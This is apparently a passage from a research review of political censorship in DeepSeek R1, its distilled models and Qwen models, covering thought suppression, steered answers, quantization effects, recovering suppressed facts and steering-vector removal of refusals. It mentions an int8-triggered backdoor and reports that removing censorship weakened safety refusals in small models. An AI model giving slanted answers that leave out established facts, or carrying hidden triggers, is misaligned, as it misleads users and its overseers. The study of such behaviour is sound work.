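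Brittleness is probably the best of the three explanations for the 70B model, though also the vaguest. In the Tiananmen example, the 8-bit model went wrong at the start of its reply by closing its thoughts immediately. A small numerical disturbance at that point could change everything that follows. But Perplexity's score of 0.2 is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the full-precision model had been only slightly more likely to answer than to refuse, it should have refused fairly often in a test of more than 1,000 examples, unless Perplexity had it choose the most likely token every time. The score suggests that the model was much more likely to answer, so rounding to 8 bits would have to disturb it quite a lot to make it refuse.

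Numerical precision has changed models' behaviour in other cases too. The forum post links to research in which quantization broke some unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge. A commenter mentions a 2023 paper in which researchers built a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that activates only in int8. These cases make the R1 1776 result less strange, but they don't identify its cause.

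Measurements could narrow down the cause, and the necessary weights are public. A researcher could subtract the weights of DeepSeek-R1-70B from those of R1 1776 70B, as another commenter suggests, and compare the differences with the int8 rounding step. Quantizing one layer at a time would show whether the refusals depend on a few sensitive layers or build up gradually across the network. The researcher should then test the same prompts in several 8-bit formats, keeping the sampling settings and the text around each question the same, because a missing start-of-thinking marker could also change whether the model thinks.

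## Whether the censorship is in the weights, and what a count of refusals misses

Full R1 still censors when people run it privately, so much of its censorship must be in the weights, not in a service filter. It is a separate question whether anyone can remove that censorship without damaging what the model knows. If a model starts answering after some intervention, that doesn't show its knowledge is intact, because the new answers could be wrong.

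### How full R1 censors

To measure how widespread R1's censorship is, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of their 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every answer in 66 of the categories. It censored 67% of answers on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least affected subjects.

R1 censored its answers to all 10,030 prompts in the researchers' main set, but it refused only 2.7% of the prompts. The other 97.3% got steered answers, which give the official Chinese position or leave out established facts. For example, when the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely follow.

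DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave steered answers to 12.9% of the same prompts and refused 0.5%. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the two models because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored.

R1's censorship also depends on the task. The researchers gave it English versions of the deleted articles they had based their categories on, and it summarized and translated them with no sign of censorship. A direct question seems to trigger the censorship more than the subject alone does.

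The answer can differ for other Chinese models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but Alibaba's web chatbot, which used the same model, was much stricter. A service filter probably causes most of the chatbot's refusals, though QwQ may also have given steered answers, which a count of clear refusals leaves out.

### Thought suppression

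Before R1 refuses or steers, it usually closes its thinking section at once, leaving it empty. Rager and colleagues call this thought suppression. They looked for it in a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals from the DeepSeek crawl. It appeared in 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), and 60% of the responses that showed it were refusals (a precision of 0.60).

Those two figures also reveal how often it appeared without a refusal:

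- It accompanied 96% of the 150 refusals, which is 144.
- Those 144 were 60% of all its appearances, so it appeared 240 times.
- The remaining 96 appearances were among the 150 non-refusals, which is 64% of them.

Thought suppression is therefore a poor way to tell refusals from answers. Its precision was 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.50 that would have come from labelling all 300 responses as refusals. The researchers read through the responses and found thought suppression in harmless replies of three sentences or fewer, and in longer answers that followed the official Chinese line.

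The 64% doesn't describe ordinary conversation, because all of these responses came from a crawl for forbidden topics. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested ordinary prompts too. They gave three of DeepSeek's distilled models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter model produced these results:

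| Type of prompt | Refused | Skipped thinking | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive in China | 32% | 75% | 31% |
| Harmful | 23% | 5% | 4% |
| Harmless | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

The model had skipped its thinking in 97% of its refusals of politically sensitive prompts, but in only 19% of its refusals of harmful ones. This suggests that it learned political censorship separately from ordinary safety refusals. On another 44% of the sensitive prompts, it skipped its thinking but didn't refuse, so an empty thinking section is a much better sign of a politically sensitive subject than of a refusal. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often echoed government positions.

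### Whether skipping the thinking causes refusals

Rager and colleagues tested whether an empty thinking section causes refusals by itself. They forced this thought suppression on 100 harmless questions that the DeepSeek model normally answers, and it refused only three, including one about types of tea and where they come from.

They then looked for a subtler effect in the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. At the point where the answer begins, they subtracted the score for "Okay" from the score for "Sorry", a common first word in DeepSeek's refusals. They did this with and without thought suppression and divided one difference by the other:

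S = (Sorry − Okay, with thought suppression) / (Sorry − Okay, with normal thinking)

The result was S = 3.43 ± 1.21. The researchers took a value above 1 to mean that thought suppression makes refusal more likely, but that follows only if the difference with normal thinking is positive. Here is what the same S would mean for two possible starting points:

| Difference with normal thinking | Difference with thought suppression | What happens to "Sorry" |
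|---|---|---|
| +2 | +6.86 | From 7 times as likely as "Okay" to about 950 times |
| −2 | −6.86 | From 7 times less likely than "Okay" to about 950 times less |

The main text reports only the ratio, so a reader can't tell which case applies. A negative starting point is quite plausible, since the model normally answers all 100 questions. Subtracting one difference from the other, instead of dividing, would have avoided the problem. For now, the three refusals are better evidence than the ratio, and they suggest a small effect.

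Making a model think has a much larger effect. Naseh and colleagues started full R1's reasoning with a neutral phrase, repeating it if necessary, and the model then reasoned and answered 97.9% of the 10,030 prompts it had previously censored. So R1 seems to censor only when the subject is sensitive and the thinking section is empty. But they counted only refusals and stock replies, so they could have missed reasoned answers that were still slanted.

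### Conflicting results for the distilled models

Naseh and colleagues also ran the 10,030 prompts on DeepSeek's six distilled models and found almost no censorship, with a rate of 0.15% for DeepSeek-R1-70B and at most 0.30% for the others. These rates are hard to reconcile with the crawl, in which DeepSeek-R1-70B refused 11 of 12 political groups, or with the 32% refusal rate that Cyberey and Evans found in the 7B model.

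The formatting around each prompt may explain the conflict. The first token after the marker that opens the thinking section effectively determines whether a distilled model skips its thinking. DeepSeek recommends putting a line break there, which makes the model think. Cyberey and Evans left it out. Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's recommended randomness setting, so they may have followed this recommendation too. The few censored replies they found in DeepSeek-R1-70B all came after some written reasoning, as we would expect if the format had forced the model to think. If this explanation is right, the line break could largely determine whether these models censor.

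DeepSeek-R1-70B may also be less censored than full R1. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, considered using it in their experiments but dropped it because it produced falsehoods much less often than full R1. They suggest in a footnote that distilling R1 into an uncensored Llama model may be the reason.

Distillation can still pass on censorship through very few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 such answers, the model censored 82% of its responses to 200 other questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When they instead used 10 different questions that all had the same refusal sentence as the answer, the rate was 98.5%. The censorship spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model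 began skipping its thinking on some science questions. Its scores on maths and science tests changed little, so a developer checking only those might not notice the censorship.

This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek-R1-70B picked up its refusals by accident, because a few unfiltered answers might be enough. But DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, not 1,000. A Qwen model may also have already leaned toward official positions, so Llama might need more examples to learn the same behavior.

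### Recovering facts from censored models

If training had erased the censored facts, changing the prompt could not bring them back. Casademunt and colleagues tested whether it had, using 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compiled more than 1,500 reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers and had a Gemini model check them. They then counted how many of these facts two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models mentioned and how many the models contradicted.

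Three approaches worked best: having the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers on other subjects, and training it further on general honesty data. After the honesty training, the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking got right over ten answers per question rose from 26% to 73%. Since none of the three approaches supplied the missing facts, the extra facts must have been in the model already.

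The two approaches that need no retraining also worked on much larger models, including R1-0528, a later version of full R1. Before the intervention, all three large models scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Afterwards they mentioned far more facts and made fewer false claims.

Censored models can also detect false statements in their own answers. When the researchers told a Qwen3 model that its own answer came from another model and asked it to judge the answer's accuracy, it did nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini.

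These results are strong evidence that the knowledge survives, but they don't show that the censorship can be fully removed, since no technique eliminated all the falsehoods. The researchers also preferred questions that Qwen3-32B sometimes answered correctly over those it always refused, so the results are weaker evidence about subjects that a model never discusses. The effects of retraining are hard to predict. Training on a standard set of chat answers made the models more truthful, but training on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions made them less truthful.

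### When removing censorship damages a model

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found a case where removing a model's censorship also seemed to remove the facts. The method takes the average difference between the model's internal activity on politically sensitive prompts and its activity on similar harmless ones. This difference is a direction, a pattern of activity associated with political sensitivity, which a researcher can subtract while the model is writing.

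In Qwen3-8B, this stopped the refusals, but almost none of the answers were accurate. The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate. The text gives a combined figure of 72% for wrong events and dates, which roughly matches the table only if vague filler is counted too. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with its censorship.

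The wrong events could also be a result of subtracting too much. Subtracting the direction once would remove it, but Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times that amount. Refusals disappeared at 8 times, which leaves the direction reversed and seven times as strong as it was originally. This can't fully explain the wrong events, because subtracting a direction associated with safety refusals never produced them in the same model, though it produced no accurate answers either.

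Frank reports that the same method cleanly removed censorship in three other models (GLM-4-9B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek's distilled 7B model), but the evidence is weak. Accurate answers across the three models rose from 15 of 32 to 17 of 32. The DeepSeek model had refused only 2 of 48 prompts before the intervention, and subtracting an unrelated direction could change its refusal count by the same amount.

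In a larger test, *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) used a related method on Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and cut its refusals of political prompts from 92% to 24%. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests, but its score on an engineering test fell from 77 to 68. Smaller models also lost some of their safety training. One with 4 billion parameters went from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 55%. The AI judge counted steered answers as refusals, so the drop in refusals wasn't just a switch from refusing to steering. But the researchers didn't measure whether the new answers were true.

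Retraining may also reduce accuracy somewhat. Naseh and colleagues ran their prompts on the full-size R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censorship. They then compared 600 of its answers with answers the original R1 gave when made to reason. Two OpenAI models judged the original more accurate in 58% and 63% of cases. One R1 1776 answer wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges chose only which answer was better, so the percentages don't show how large either model's errors were.

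Together, these studies suggest that censorship training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, and that undoing it can damage the model when the method is crude or the model is small. The Qwen3-8B result is a reason to check a model's factual accuracy after an intervention, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge and the censorship are inseparable.

### Steered answers and the crawler's blind spot

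A model can stop refusing without becoming any more informative. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to several generations of Qwen models, and had a Gemini model score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda):

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
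| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

An audit that counted only refusals would give the two newest models a perfect score. But the trend is based on 16 questions and could easily change with more. When Frank expanded a separate comparison from 8 questions to 32, one model's apparent bias fell from 88 percentage points to 9. The Gemini judge also tends to label responses as evasive when people don't. In another part of the study, it labelled 43 responses as evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14.

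Human reviewers confirmed that steering is common. They read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and found propaganda in 94% of those from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, although neither model ever refused to answer.

An answer can also avoid the subject. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects that Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 requests (1.9%) returned an error or a blank reply. In another 72, R1's reasoning mentioned the subject but its final answer contained none of the keywords from the prompt. This measure is crude, because a good answer could use different words, but the pattern never appeared on 20 unrelated subjects. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, so they couldn't separate the effects of the weights from a filter's.

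Language changes the form of censorship too. In experiments on ten models, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused less and deflected more in Chinese than in English. The Chinese models also refused requests about China much more often than otherwise identical requests about other places. Requests to organize people increased refusals more than criticism of the government did, even when the planned action supported the government.

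Pan and Xu also measured the length and accuracy of answers, which caught some of what refusal counts miss. According to Frank, refusal rates in that study ranged from 10% to 60% across the models.

The crawler also misses steering, because its refusal test counts a steered answer as an answer. Among the censored prompts written by a language model, which most resemble the crawler's own requests, full R1 refused 7.8% and steered the rest. At that rate, if each refusal were independent, the chance of at least three refusals in six attempts would be about 0.8%, so the crawler would miss almost every topic even though R1 had censored every answer. Refusals probably cluster on a few subjects, such as Tiananmen Square, and the crawler could still find those. But a crawl of full R1 might well produce a shorter list of forbidden topics than the crawl of DeepSeek-R1-70B did, even if full R1 censors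 more.

Recording whether the model skipped its thinking would take almost no effort and would flag many of these steered answers. But it would also flag some short, harmless replies, and it would have missed the evasive answers that Qiu and colleagues found, because in those cases R1 reasoned about the subject and then left it out of its answer.
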